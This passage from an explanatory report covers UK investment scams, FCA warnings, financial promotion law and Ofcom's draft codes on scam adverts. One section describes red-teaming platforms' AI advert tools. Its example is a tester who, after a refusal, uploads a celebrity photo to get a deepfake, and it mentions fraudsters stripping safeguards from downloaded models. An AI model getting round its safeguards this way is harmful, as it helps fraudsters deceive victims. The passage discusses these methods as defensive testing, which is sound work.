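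The FCA publishes the number of warnings it issues but not how long it takes to issue them. In the last quarter of 2024 it received 4,302 reports about potential unauthorised business, roughly seven for each warning. This ratio doesn't show how many reports the FCA ignored, because several people may report the same firm and some reports will be mistaken. The median time from the first report to the warning would be far more useful, and the FCA presumably has the dates to calculate it.

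The FCA issued 2,329 warnings in 2025, only 4% more than in 2024, while investment fraud reports to the police rose by about a third. The FCA could be falling behind, or each scam could be reaching more victims. About two-thirds of the 2025 warnings (1,528) concerned crypto, according to the FCA's *Information on crypto-related alerts* (2026).

Publishing warnings faster would risk harming honest businesses. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2024) considered the case of a licensed insolvency practitioner whose firm the FCA had wrongly put on its warning list. The FCA had sent a letter close to a holiday period and got no reply. The Commissioner thought the FCA could reasonably have used registered post or written again, but did not suggest it should have delayed the listing. A second letter would have let the FCA correct the mistake sooner. That seems a sensible balance, since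 a firm with a known address can answer a letter and most scam websites won't.

An earlier warning might still have helped Kate. Daniel used a story about US dollars to explain a missing record, but it would have been a poor answer to an official warning to avoid KnightPips. Even a warning list that was updated very quickly would miss scams in their first days, though, and AI makes it cheaper to relaunch the same scam under a new name.

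### Does Firm Checker prevent fraud?

No published evidence shows that people who use Firm Checker lose less money to fraud. The FCA says it tested the tool with consumers to make sure it was effective and easy to use, but that is different from measuring what happens when a fraudster is on the phone.

The available figures are about use of the tool. In July 2026 the FCA estimated that people had used it more than 1.9 million times since January 2025. The FCA also said that, after an advertising campaign in early 2026, warning messages about firms "helped protect" an average of 694 consumers a week, an increase of 49%. The campaign included a fake cash machine at London Waterloo station, from which the FCA's mascot, Emil the Seal, warned commuters about investment scams.

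The FCA did not explain in its announcement how it decided that a message had protected someone. If the 694 are people who saw a warning after searching for a firm, some of them would never have invested and others may have gone ahead anyway. They would also account for only 2% or 3% of the tool's average weekly use. A search that finds nothing can also stop a scam, but nobody has counted how often this happens.

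Firm Checker doesn't need to prevent much fraud to be worth having. At the average loss of £28,188, stopping about 90 cases would cover the reported £2.5 million cost of building it, though not the cost of running and advertising it. A good test would have an actor press volunteers to invest in a mixture of genuine and fraudulent offers, including clones, and let half the volunteers use Firm Checker. Report Fraud could also ask victims whether they had checked the firm and what they had found.

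*FCA launches new Firm Checker tool to tackle financial fraud* (Jones, 2025) quotes an early sceptic, Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection technology to banks. Frost argued that no search tool would meaningfully reduce fraud. The problem, he said, was fraudsters pointing victims to registered firms as proof and then diverting them elsewhere to invest, not consumers choosing unregistered firms. He wanted action against manipulation on social media and the networks of accounts that move the money.

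Frost is right about the weakness but overstates it. KnightPips was not a registered firm, and neither it nor Daniel needed a registered firm as a decoy. Nearly nine in ten of the FCA's alerts in late 2024 were not about clones, which suggests that plenty of fraudsters still don't borrow a real firm's identity. That share measures alerts about firms, not victims or money lost, so decoys and clones could still account for much of the loss. Fraudsters will also have more reason to use them if more people start checking firms.

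In its launch announcement, the FCA told people to check that the contact details matched, which deals with clones, and described Firm Checker as "one of a number of ways" to protect oneself. It did not discuss fraudsters who send a victim to a genuine firm and then on to a fake one. Telling people to check every company that will receive their money would help protect them from this.

Lisa McKinnon-Lower, a lawyer at Spencer West, welcomed the tool but told Jones that the people fraudsters most often target may struggle with online checks, especially under pressure from a caller. She also said that clones and misleading permissions could create a false sense of security. Her concern fits Kate's experience better than Frost's does, and is harder to address with a better website.

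Report Fraud, the police reporting service, calls Firm Checker one of the most effective ways to avoid clones and other fraudulent firms. That is plausible for people who compare the contact details they were given with those listed, but the tool could make a clone more convincing to people who only check that the firm is authorised.

### Asking a chatbot instead

Some people will ask an AI chatbot whether an investment is safe. The FCA's August 2026 research, *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, suggests that many who do misunderstand what protection they have. The FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers.

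Almost half (44%) wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly thought they would get compensation through the FSCS or the Ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based on AI alone. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although it would probably regulate a tool built specifically to give financial advice.

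The same people were more realistic about accuracy. Most (73%) knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they needed to check its sources. Their bigger misunderstanding was about what happens after a mistake. The survey ran on a single day through an online research platform, so the percentages may be off by several points, but even a figure well below 44% would mean that many people are relying on protection that doesn't exist.

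A chatbot's answer does not replace a check of the Register. The chatbot may rely on old information, while the FCA can change a firm's status at any time. It may also repeat a scam firm's own claims from the web, where fraudsters can publish large numbers of AI-written articles and reviews. Clone scams use the name of a real authorised firm. If a user asks about that name, the chatbot may correctly answer that the firm is authorised, but this does not show that the caller works for it.

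In October 2026 the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, called on AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers to financial answers (Grice, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, 2026). Her request did not create a new rule. Disclaimers could correct the belief that the FCA regulates chatbots if people read them, but they wouldn't make a wrong answer about a firm easier to spot.

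Chatbots can still help. A current model could probably tell Kate that trading in US dollars doesn't exempt a firm from UK regulation, and unlike Daniel, it wouldn't earn commission from her. She would still need to look up the firm herself on the FCA's website, typing in the address because a link in a chatbot's answer, like one in an email, can lead to a fake page.

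## Who may lawfully advertise an investment

The law on financial promotions restricts who may offer an investment, so it applies before the point at which people usually check a firm. Under section 21 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, nobody acting in the course of business may invite or induce people to invest unless they are an authorised firm, an authorised firm has approved the content, or an exemption applies. Breaking this rule is a crime under section 25 of the Act. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both, as the FCA noted in *Influencers fined for issuing unauthorised financial promotions*.

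Section 21 covers only promotions made "in the course of business", so it applies to an influencer paid by a trading firm but not to a friend who recommends a fund over dinner. An organiser can't avoid the rule by getting someone else to post, because causing a communication counts as making it. The rule also covers promotions from abroad if they can have an effect in the UK. However, it applies only to investments the Treasury has specified, such as shares, funds and contracts for difference (bets on whether a price will rise or fall). Whisky casks and fine wine usually fall outside it, though lying to sell them is still fraud.

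Prosecutors don't have to prove that the promoter was dishonest or that anyone lost money. The promoter has a defence if they reasonably believed that an authorised firm had prepared or approved the content, or if they took all reasonable precautions.

A customer may also be able to get out of a deal that was advertised unlawfully. The law firm Linklaters' *FCA's final warning for cryptoasset firms* points out that the resulting contract may be unenforceable against a UK customer. This is useful against a real trading firm but little use against a fake one, which already has the money and has no intention of going to court.

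### Exemptions and approval

The exemptions are in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Financial Promotion) Order 2005*. They cover, for example, promotions to investment professionals and some promotions of unlisted companies to people who have signed a statement that they are wealthy or experienced investors. Most depend on who receives the promotion, so they rarely cover an online advert that anyone can see.

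The Order also exempts some one-off personal communications. Sending ten thousand AI-written messages is an organised marketing campaign, which counts heavily against the exemption, even if each message looks personal because it mentions the recipient's job or savings.

An unauthorised business normally needs an authorised firm to approve its promotions before it can advertise to the general public. Since 7 February 2024, a firm has needed specific FCA permission to approve promotions for businesses outside its group, according to the FCA's *Financial promotions data 2024* (2025). Approvers must report to the FCA every six months and take reasonable steps to check that the promotions still comply. One approver uses software that detects changes to its clients' websites. Such checks matter more now that a client can use AI to produce dozens of slightly different versions of an approved advert,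 because the approval covers only the content the approver saw.

The value of an approval depends on how well the approving firm checks the advert. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards* (2026) summarises the FCA's May 2026 review of ten firms that approve adverts. Some had approved adverts with unsubstantiated claims, or let ordinary investors see promotions meant for professionals. Others relied on templates from third parties instead of doing their own checks. Ten firms are too few to show how common these failures are, but the review does show that a lawfully approved advert can still be poor.

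The approval route also gives fraudsters a better excuse than Daniel's story about US dollars. A salesman can say that his firm is missing from the Register because another firm approves its adverts, which is sometimes true. Because anyone can type "approved by" under an advert, the safe response is to ask which firm approved it, look that firm up and contact it using the details on Firm Checker.

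### Cryptoassets

Crypto promotions came under section 21 on 8 October 2023, according to *Cryptoasset financial promotions* by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A crypto business can advertise lawfully if it is authorised, if an authorised firm approves the promotion or if it qualifies for an exemption. One temporary exemption lets crypto firms promote their own products if they have registered with the FCA under the money-laundering rules.

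The FCA's rules require risk warnings, a 24-hour cooling-off period and record-keeping, and ban incentives to invest, according to the law firm Herrington Carmichael's *From Experimental to Established*. A crypto advert that offers UK consumers a joining bonus is therefore suspicious, even if it otherwise looks professional.

The position changes on 25 October 2027, when crypto firms will need full authorisation to carry on regulated business in the UK. The FCA's *Cryptoasset firms* explains what this means for firms that currently rely on an approver:

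- A firm that applies for authorisation between 30 September 2026 and 28 February 2027 can keep using its approver until the FCA decides, even if the decision comes after the new rules start.
- A firm that applies later can use its approver only until the new rules start. If the FCA still hasn't decided by then, the firm may send promotions only about contracts that customers already have.
- A firm that hasn't applied by the start date must have wound down its UK business.

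Fraudsters won't apply for authorisation, so the change won't stop them from advertising. It should make them easier to recognise, because a missing record will have fewer innocent explanations once crypto firms can no longer operate in the UK with only an approver or a registration.

### Why using AI makes no legal difference

Section 21 applies to financial promotions regardless of how they are made. According to the official notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the section "reflects changing technologies" and the blurred line between adverts and unsolicited calls. A deepfake of Martin Lewis and a typed letter are both financial promotions if they invite people to invest, though Lewis himself has not communicated the deepfake. Someone who sets up an AI system to write and post adverts is still responsible for them, because that person caused the communication.

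The consequences of an AI-written sentence such as "guaranteed returns of 9% a month" depend on who is behind the promotion.

A fraudster who posts such an advert commits an offence under section 21, but the fraud itself is usually the more serious crime and carries up to ten years in prison. The FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes a man who was sentenced to seven and a half years after taking over £1 million from 238 investors in a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Another received two years for fraud and for giving investment advice without authorisation. Section 21 is still useful against fraudsters because the FCA can act on the advert alone, without first finding a victim or proving that anyone lied.

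An unauthorised promoter who is paid to post an investment claim on social media has probably committed an offence if no authorised firm approved it, even if they sincerely believe in the scheme. Using an AI-written script is no defence, but they might have one if they had good reason to think that an authorised firm had approved the claim.

An authorised firm that publishes the claim breaches the FCA's requirement that promotions be fair, clear and not misleading, and it can't blame the software. It doesn't breach section 21, because it may issue its own promotions. The FCA can make the firm withdraw the advert, restrict its marketing or fine it. If the firm misled people knowingly or recklessly, it may also have committed a separate crime.

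The FCA got authorised firms to amend or withdraw 19,766 promotions in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023. Claims management companies, which pursue compensation for customers over matters such as housing disrepair and car finance, accounted for 46% of the total. Most of this work did not concern investment scams, and the figures don't show how many of the promotions used AI. The FCA also restricted the ability of 20 firms to issue or approve promotions, 18 at their own request.

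### What the FCA does about illegal promotions

The FCA mostly deals with people it doesn't regulate by publishing warnings and asking others to take material down. It also took down more than 190 scam websites in 2025/26 with the help of new analytical tools. It had announced the closure of 1,600 websites the year before, but the two figures may count different things, so they aren't good evidence that the FCA is doing less.

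The reported rise in FCA enforcement against "finfluencers", social media personalities who promote financial products, is less impressive than it looks. Baxter's *FCA finfluencer enforcement action increases 174% in 2025* reports 74 actions in 2025, up from 27 in 2024. But the FCA's own data for 2024 list 20 interviews under caution and 38 warnings, which already come to 58. Almost all of the 2025 actions also seem to come from a single week in June, when regulators in several countries acted together, as they did again with more countries in April 2026.

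| FCA action | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators taking part worldwide | 9 | 17 |
| New warnings | 50 | 34 |
| Warning or cease-and-desist letters | 11 | 4 |
| Takedown requests | 650 | 120 (accounts) |
| Criminal cases | 3 arrests, 6 proceedings | 1 guilty plea, proceedings against 2 more people |

The fall in takedown requests may reflect only a change in what the FCA counted. One account can hold many adverts, and the April accounts contained 1,267 illegal adverts, which had reached at least 2.3 million UK accounts. The FCA took both figures from Meta's platforms alone, so the full totals were probably higher.

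Courts have punished the promoters lightly. Seven influencers with a combined 4.5 million Instagram followers pleaded guilty to promoting an unauthorised foreign exchange scheme, and Southwark Crown Court sentenced them in February 2026. The trade magazine MPA's *Sanctions add to growing regulatory scrutiny of online promotions* lists individual fines of £820, £938 and £974. The court did not fine two of the seven but ordered them to pay costs of £1,770 and £2,866.

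In November a court sentenced the reality television star Aaron Chalmers and another promoter, Jason Agbodza, over a similar scheme (Investment Week, *'Cheeky, colourful and full of mischief'*, 2026). Chalmers, who had more than two million followers, was fined £3,072 (Coleman, *Aaron Chalmers Fined £3,072 for Illegal FX Promotion*, 2026). A further defendant has pleaded not guilty, and the court set a trial date in July (Professional Adviser, *Court sets trial date in illegal financial promotions case*, 2026).

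The FCA had spent almost £250,000 on two operations against finfluencers by August 2026 (Professional Adviser, *Cost of FCA action over illegal finfluencer promotions hits almost £250,000*, 2026). Fines of about £1,000 recover very little of that. Prosecutions don't need to pay for themselves, and some of the money may have gone on unfinished cases, but a fine that small is unlikely to deter anyone whom a trading scheme pays well. The conviction and the headlines may matter more to someone who earns a living from their reputation, but they don't matter to an invented influencer with an AI-generated face.

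### Promoters the FCA can't reach

A UK court could summon all of these defendants. Section 21 applies equally to people in a scam compound in South-East Asia, but the FCA would need to identify them and get another country to help arrest them.

The FCA's case against HTX, an offshore crypto exchange, shows how hard enforcement can be even when the business is large and well known. The FCA alleges that HTX illegally promoted crypto to UK consumers, and calls the case its first enforcement action against a crypto firm under the 2023 rules, according to the law firm Freeths' *Crypto promotions under fire*. The FCA brought its High Court claim partly against "persons unknown" so that the case could go ahead without the operators' names.

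If the FCA wins an injunction and HTX ignores it, the people responsible could face prison, unlimited fines and seizure of assets for contempt of court. Another law firm, Burness Paull, says in *Reaching through the screen* that contempt would also be easier to prove than the original offence. The FCA would still have to find those people or their assets. Solicitors Journal's *FCA v HTX* raises doubts about how the FCA would enforce a judgment if the operators stay anonymous or don't submit to the English court.

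Most scammers are smaller than HTX and can abandon a name when it attracts attention. In 2024 the FCA used automated tools to assess around 480,000 new websites that might be offering financial services without permission. As a result, it reviewed just over 3,700 websites and social media accounts and issued more than 1,600 warnings. The tools find illegal sites, but the FCA may still not know who runs them.

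### What the FCA can require of platforms

Removing an advert is often quicker than finding the advertiser, but the FCA usually has to ask the social media company to remove it. Its power to make a firm withdraw a promotion applies to firms it authorises, and a social media company doesn't need authorisation just to sell advertising space.

In principle, the FCA could also ask a court for an order against a platform that was knowingly involved in a breach, or argue that a platform communicates the adverts it sells and targets. That argument is uncertain because the 2005 Order exempts "mere conduits", businesses that carry other people's material without selecting or changing it. It is debatable whether this describes a system that chooses which users see each advert. The FCA's *PERG 8.2 Introduction* notes that the Treasury removed or amended some exemptions after Brexit. These changes may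 have strengthened the FCA's position, but scammers could post new videos long before a test case was decided.

Platforms respond very differently to requests to remove unlawful content. In 2024, X and Discord refused except in exceptional circumstances. TikTok and Meta were more cooperative over HTX, and had blocked its accounts for UK users by about February and May respectively. Burness Paull considers such blocks more effective than an injunction. But they may not have lasted, because in February 2026 the FCA said HTX had continued to publish illegal promotions on platforms including TikTok, Facebook and Instagram.

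The April 2026 figures suggest that platforms could do much more without new technology. Of the 1,267 illegal adverts on Meta's services, 66% came from firms or individuals already on the FCA's Warning List. That share may be unusually high if the FCA started by searching for names it knew. Even so, more than 800 adverts came from advertisers Meta could have found on a free public list, and its own rules already barred them.

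## What the Online Safety Act requires of platforms on scam adverts

The FCA can usually only ask platforms to remove illegal adverts, but the Online Safety Act 2023 gives platforms legal duties, which Ofcom enforces. The duties on users' fraudulent posts have applied since March 2025. Those on paid-for adverts won't apply until Ofcom finishes its codes of practice, so Ofcom can't yet fine a platform for failing to deal with scam adverts.

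### Posts and paid-for adverts

The duties on posts apply to both large and small platforms. *Social Media* (Clark, 2025), a technology minister's written answer to Parliament, explains that the Act lists fraud as a priority offence. Platforms must therefore take steps to keep fraudulent posts from appearing and swiftly remove any that do.

Section 38 covers paid-for adverts on the biggest social media services, and section 39 covers those on the biggest search engines. Ofcom explains that both sections require "proportionate systems and processes" designed to prevent people from seeing fraudulent adverts, limit how long they stay up and remove them swiftly once the platform knows about them. The duty is to run good systems, so a single scam advert on Instagram wouldn't prove that Meta had broken the law. Ofcom would have to show that Meta's systems weren't good enough, given how serious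 the harm is and how much control Meta has over where adverts appear.

Section 40 lists the offences that make an advert fraudulent. They include financial services offences as well as fraud, so an unlawful financial promotion can count even if nobody can prove the promoter lied.

The codes will describe how platforms can meet these duties. A platform that adopts the measures in the codes gets a "safe harbour", meaning the law treats it as having complied. It may use other methods, but would need to be able to show that they meet the duties.

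### When the rules start, and for whom

Ofcom published its draft advertising codes on 10 July 2026 and closed the consultation on 2 October. It plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027, according to its *Overview*, and the codes then have to go through Parliament. The codes on illegal posts took effect about three months after they were published in December 2024. A similar gap would bring the advertising codes into force around autumn 2027.

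Martin Lewis, founder of the consumer website MoneySavingExpert, who sued Facebook over scam adverts in 2018, criticised the delay in May and said he expected it to last until the end of 2027 (MoneySavingExpert, 2026). He said campaigners had originally been told to expect a consultation in 2025.

On 1 December 2026 the government backed the draft proposals. Lucy Rigby, the Treasury minister responsible for financial services, said people would expect a scam advert on television or in a newspaper to disappear immediately, but social media seemed to be different (Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams* (2026)). Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Home Office also supports the proposals. KBY Technologies' *Scam Adverts on Social Media* (2026) reports that the government's statement endorsed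 four in particular: making advertising accounts harder to get, keeping banned advertisers out, checking financial advertisers and testing AI tools.

Ministers' support makes political trouble for the codes less likely, but it doesn't change what platforms have to do today. The government said Ofcom would be able to enforce the advertising code from next year, which is realistic only if any further delay is no more than a few months.

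Ofcom (2026) published its register of categorised services on the same day as the drafts. A social media service is in Category 1 if it recommends content to users and has 34 million UK users, or 7 million if users can also share or forward content. Search services are in Category 2A if they have more than 7 million UK users. According to AJ Bell's *Tech firms must "stamp out" scam adverts under UK's Ofcom proposals*, the services that face the toughest measures include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Reddit. Ofcom gives Snapchat as another example of a Category 1 service. The rules would therefore cover both Farage deepfakes that Lipson's interviewees saw on Instagram and YouTube, if they were paid-for adverts.

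The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for the biggest platforms, so a company with qualifying revenue of £100 billion could be fined £10 billion. In serious cases Ofcom can also apply to disrupt a platform's business in the UK. Meta is fighting Ofcom in court to reduce the proposed fines, according to Which?'s *Big Tech must tackle scam ads or face fines*.

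### Keeping fraudsters from buying adverts

Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Summary of each section* (2026) describes nearly 40 proposed measures for platforms, with particular emphasis on advertising accounts. This emphasis makes sense if a few advertisers place a large share of the scam adverts, as Gen Digital found on Meta's services.

Each platform would carry out a fraud indicator assessment to identify which features of an advert or account suggest fraud. It would update the assessment at least once a year and look for new warning signs in between. Ofcom's listed signs include deepfakes, the use of public figures or brands, odd web addresses and suspicious account behaviour. AI-generated material is a weak sign on its own because so many honest advertisers use it. A new account that uses a politician's face to promote an investment is much more suspicious, and the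 assessment would cover such combinations of signs.

Platforms would also check that account holders work for the person or business they advertise. This should make it harder for criminals to advertise as a clone of a real firm, although they may try to pass the check with AI-made documents, as they already do at banks. A fraudster could also open an account as a small gardening business and later use it to advertise with a Farage video. To address this, Ofcom would have platforms repeat the checks when an account changes in a relevant way, which will work only if the platform notices the change.

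KnightPips might have passed this check, because Daniel really did represent it. Ofcom proposes a separate financial services verification measure to check whether an advertiser may lawfully promote investments.

A platform would restrict an account that shows signs of risk, even if the account had not yet posted anything fraudulent. For instance, it might limit how many people a new account can reach until someone has reviewed the account's first adverts.

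Fraudsters can avoid many of these checks by hijacking an honest business's account. Every advertising account would therefore need a security mechanism, and its owner would need an easy way to report a takeover. A second login step would be an obvious choice, since a stolen password alone would no longer be enough to get in.

Platforms would have to ban account holders who post fraudulent adverts and take reasonable steps to keep them from coming back. If a platform's own rules already prohibit fraudulent adverts, it could ban someone for breaking those rules without deciding whether each advert amounted to a crime, which should be quicker. Advertisers could appeal, and the platform would have to restore any account it had banned by mistake.

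A ban is of limited use if the same person can open another account, but platforms can find linked accounts, especially when they share information. In *Economic Crime Plan launched*, a speech on 3 December, the fraud minister, Hanson (2026), said that sharing 1,000 "signals" had led to the removal of 50,000 fraudulent accounts and 5,000 websites. He didn't say how many of the accounts had bought adverts or how many of their owners had returned.

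### Removing the adverts that get through

Under the drafts, platforms would review any advert they had reason to suspect and swiftly take it down if it was fraudulent. They would need enough trained moderators and a policy for deciding which adverts to review first. Each platform would set its own performance targets, so "swiftly" could mean different things on different services.

A user's complaint would count as a reason to suspect an advert unless the complaint was manifestly unfounded. Platforms would also set up a dedicated channel for trusted flaggers, organisations with expertise in spotting fraud, such as law enforcement bodies.

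The duties could significantly help the FCA, whose removal requests X and Discord mostly refused in 2024. Once they take effect, a categorised service would have to swiftly remove any fraudulent advert the FCA reported to it. The FCA still couldn't order the removal, but Ofcom could take action against a platform that routinely ignored such reports.

Each platform would also publish an advert library, a searchable public record of every advert that UK users could see. Adverts would stay in it while they were live and for a year afterwards. The library would show each advert and its links, the names of the advertiser and account, any previous account names, and the intended audience.

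Outside software could search the library automatically, so the FCA could check it against the Warning List every day. Most of the illegal adverts it found on Meta's services in April 2026 came from names already on that list, so a routine search could have found many of them sooner.

The library would be less useful against a fraudster who uses a new name and has AI reword every advert. Ofcom's minimum requirements include searches by keyword, exact phrase and account, but not by face. Someone looking for deepfakes of Martin Lewis would find only the adverts that mention him in the text, unless they downloaded the videos and ran their own face-matching software. Platforms would also need to update the library only once a day, although a scam advert can do much of its damage in a few hours.

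### Making senior managers responsible

Ofcom argues that platforms don't have strong enough reasons to deal with scam adverts voluntarily. The victim bears the loss, the platform earns money from the advert, and checks make advertising space slower and more expensive to sell. A platform pays nothing when one of its adverts leads someone to a fraudulent shop, whereas a shop usually pays a fee when a customer disputes a card payment. Competition puts little pressure on platforms to act, because Google and Meta sell most of the UK's search and display advertising.

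Ofcom's governance measures are meant to make fraud a concern for a company's leaders. The board, or other most senior body, would review compliance every year. A named person would be accountable to that body for the advertising duties, and other senior managers would have written statements of their responsibilities. An internal team would independently check that the measures were working.

These arrangements would make it harder for a company to claim that nobody senior knew about a problem, and the annual reviews could give Ofcom useful evidence in an investigation. But the arrangements won't stop scam adverts by themselves. The named person would be accountable to the company's own board, which also cares about advertising revenue, so the threat of a large fine probably matters more.

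### Testing platforms' AI advert tools

Large platforms now offer advertisers AI tools that can write an advert, create its pictures or produce a video with a voiceover. One advertiser told Ofcom they could have an advert with 100 variations in about five minutes. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 2* (2026) proposes a measure, F1, that would make platforms test whether fraudsters could misuse these tools.

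F1 covers tools that a categorised service offers to advertisers for creating paid-for adverts that UK users could see on it. The tool must generate new content or substantially change existing content in response to a prompt (text, an image, a recording or a video). It counts even if another company built it or advertisers use it on a separate website that the platform effectively controls. Tools that only adjust colours, schedule a campaign or report its results don't count.

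The platform, or a company it hires, would test the tool before launch, again as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards, and then regularly for as long as advertisers used it. Ofcom suggests methods such as red teaming, in which testers act as fraudsters and try to get around the safeguards. For example, a tester might ask for a video of Martin Lewis recommending a trading app. If the tool refused, the tester might upload his photograph instead of naming him. The testers would record which tricks worked and figures such as the share of outputs that were fraudulent.

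If the tests revealed a weakness, the platform would have to take appropriate steps to fix or reduce it. For example, a platform whose tool produced videos of celebrities might block prompts that named them and scan the videos for their faces. The platform would also keep a log of its tests, findings and decisions, normally for at least three years, and make sure the staff who develop and oversee the tool used the log.

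Ofcom lists pausing the tool as one possible response to a serious risk, but platforms wouldn't automatically have to pause it after a failed test. They would choose their own methods, metrics and schedules, so there would be no common pass mark. If two platforms got equally bad results, one might withdraw its tool while the other added a filter and kept its tool running.

The evidence that testing works is encouraging but indirect. Ofcom cites an internal Microsoft evaluation in which repeated red teaming and fixes reduced a model's harmful output by 75% on average. The evaluation wasn't specifically about scam adverts, and Microsoft was assessing its own work.

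It is also unclear how often fraudsters use the platforms' own tools. One platform told Ofcom that some campaigns it had restricted for fraud-related reasons were made partly with its tool. Some others said they didn't consider their tools a risk factor. Ofcom provisionally disagreed and expects testing to produce more evidence.

The testing is cheap enough to be worth doing anyway. Ofcom estimates that it would cost £27,100 to £160,000 to build a testing system for one text-and-image tool and run the first test, with around 500 prompts. Each later test would cost £3,400 to £26,100, and maintenance would cost £6,800 to £40,000 a year. At the top of these ranges, monthly tests and maintenance would cost about £350,000 a year. Computing, fixes and tests of video tools would cost extra, but a company the size of Meta or Google could easily afford the total.

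The main weakness of F1 is that fraudsters can make their adverts with tools outside the platform. Honest advertisers told Ofcom that they also used outside tools such as ChatGPT, Canva and Nano Banana. A fraudster could use one of those, or download a model and remove its safeguards, and then upload the finished deepfake as an ordinary video. The platform's tests of its own tool would not prevent this.

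F1 also excludes general-purpose AI tools that a platform offers to all its users for purposes other than paid-for advertising. So a fraudster might be able to make a picture with a company's public chatbot and use it in an advert on the same company's social network.

Measure F1 may do more to stop fraudsters from producing many versions of a scam advert than from making the first one. Someone who already had a deepfake could upload it to a platform's tool and ask for 100 versions with different wording and backgrounds, which would help them evade software that looks for exact copies. The measure covers this use because the tool would substantially change existing content. But tests that use only written prompts would miss it, so platforms should also test their tools with known scam videos.

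### Automated detection

Automated detection could catch adverts made with outside tools, because it examines the advert itself. Ofcom intends to propose that platforms use "proactive technology", which looks for fraudulent adverts without relying on complaints. It might compare new adverts with known scams or look for the faces that fraudsters most often copy. The July drafts do not include this measure, but they would require platforms to explain any proactive technology they used for their advertising duties.

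This is a large omission because, without detection software, a platform has to rely more on account checks and on users who recognise a scam. Many people didn't recognise the fake celebrity advert in Ofcom's test, and people who believe an advert don't report it.

Ofcom said in July that it would consult on the details in autumn 2026, after deciding on similar technology for users' posts. It isn't clear whether that consultation has opened. Anadolu Agency and Business Quarter didn't mention it when they reported the government's support at the start of December. On 6 December KBY Technologies still described it as planned for the autumn, but relied on a law firm's July summary.

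If consultation on the detection measures starts late, they could fall behind the other measures. The July consultation ran for 12 weeks. Another of the same length starting in January 2027 would end in the spring, leaving Ofcom only a few months to consider the responses before its mid-2027 deadline.

### Estimated losses, costs and reactions

Ofcom estimates that UK victims lose an average of more than £200 million a year to scam adverts. Among adults who use the internet, 51% have come across adverts that might be fraudulent, and 36% see them frequently. These percentages probably depend on what people recognised or suspected, so they may leave out the most convincing adverts.

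The £200 million covers fake shops and other scams as well as investments. Even if it were all investment fraud, paid-for adverts would account for only about a quarter of the £879.8 million that people reported losing to investment fraud in 2025. The true share could be higher, because the two figures come from different methods and victims may not remember or report where a scam began. But the comparison suggests that most investment fraud losses start in other ways, which the advertising codes wouldn't directly prevent.

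Ofcom accepts that the whole package of measures could be expensive for some platforms but thinks the benefits justify the cost. If the measures halved the losses from scam adverts, they would save victims about £100 million a year. That would justify them even if they cost 0.2% of the UK digital advertising market, which was worth £40.5 billion in 2025. Ofcom says no major platform currently has all the measures in place.

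Ofcom is still considering the consultation responses, and the main groups' views are easier to find in their other statements. Consumer groups mostly want faster action. In a joint letter with MoneySavingExpert in May, before the drafts came out, Which? said that platforms weren't willing to add the "friction" that responsible advertising needs. The two groups welcomed ministers' criticism of the platforms but complained that the government was taking no meaningful action apart from a data-sharing scheme. Lewis also objected that platforms didn't check who their advertisers were. The draft account checks would address much of his objection, but not the delay.

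Banks also want technology companies to do more. UK Finance said in June that two-thirds of APP scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). Banks have a financial interest in making this case because they pay for most refunds. The figure presumably includes scams that begin with posts, messages and marketplace listings, so it doesn't show how many begin with paid-for adverts.

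The platforms' own views are harder to assess. Ofcom withheld the names of the companies that told it their AI tools weren't a risk, and Meta's court case is about fines, not the individual measures. The FCA supports the proposals and, like Ofcom, has told platforms not to wait for the final rules. Some may improve early, but their incentives are too weak to count on it.

### What the rules leave out

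Whether a platform has a duty to deal with a scam depends on where and how the scam appears.

| Where the scam appears | Duties on user content (in force) | Duties on paid-for adverts (waiting for codes) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid-for advert on a categorised service | No | Yes |
| Ordinary post on social media | Yes | No |
| Private message in a chat app | Yes | No |
| Paid-for advert on a smaller social network | No | No |
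| Email, text message or live one-to-one voice call | No | No |

Fraudsters who can't buy adverts may post their videos as ordinary content instead. They could no longer pay to reach a large audience or choose who is in it, but the new checks on advertising accounts wouldn't apply to them, and their videos wouldn't appear in the advert libraries.

Private messages are the most common way for fraudsters to reach people online, according to Ofcom, followed by adverts. Rigby complained that scam adverts appear directly in people's messages. The draft codes would cover an advert in a categorised service's inbox if the service sold the space, but not a message from a scammer's own account. The duties on user content do cover that message, but the Act doesn't allow Ofcom's codes to recommend proactive technology for scanning private messages. Platforms therefore depend heavily on people reporting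 scam messages.

The user thresholds exempt smaller services from the Act's duties on paid-for adverts. A social network with 6 million UK users, for example, has to deal with fraudulent posts under the Act, but not fraudulent paid-for adverts. Fraudsters would reach fewer people on smaller services, and many probably won't bother while they can easily advertise on the largest platforms. If the codes make that harder, smaller services will become more attractive to fraudsters.

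Some categorised services also show adverts that other companies have sold and placed. In this "open-display" market, intermediaries run an automatic auction for each space, and the platform may not know who the advertiser is or be able to see the advert. Ofcom proposes that a platform without the control to apply a measure should use "all reasonable endeavours" to get as close to it as possible. The platform could, for example, require an intermediary to review an advert reported by a user and prevent it from appearing again. It wouldn't have to do anything commercially unreasonable, but losing some revenue wouldn't normally be an excuse.

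This exception probably leaves a small gap, because most of the large services Ofcom asked sell adverts through their own systems, where the full measures would apply. Platforms would also have to record which measures they couldn't apply and what they did instead. The open-display market matters more on websites outside the Act's categories, such as many news sites, where the advertising duties don't apply.

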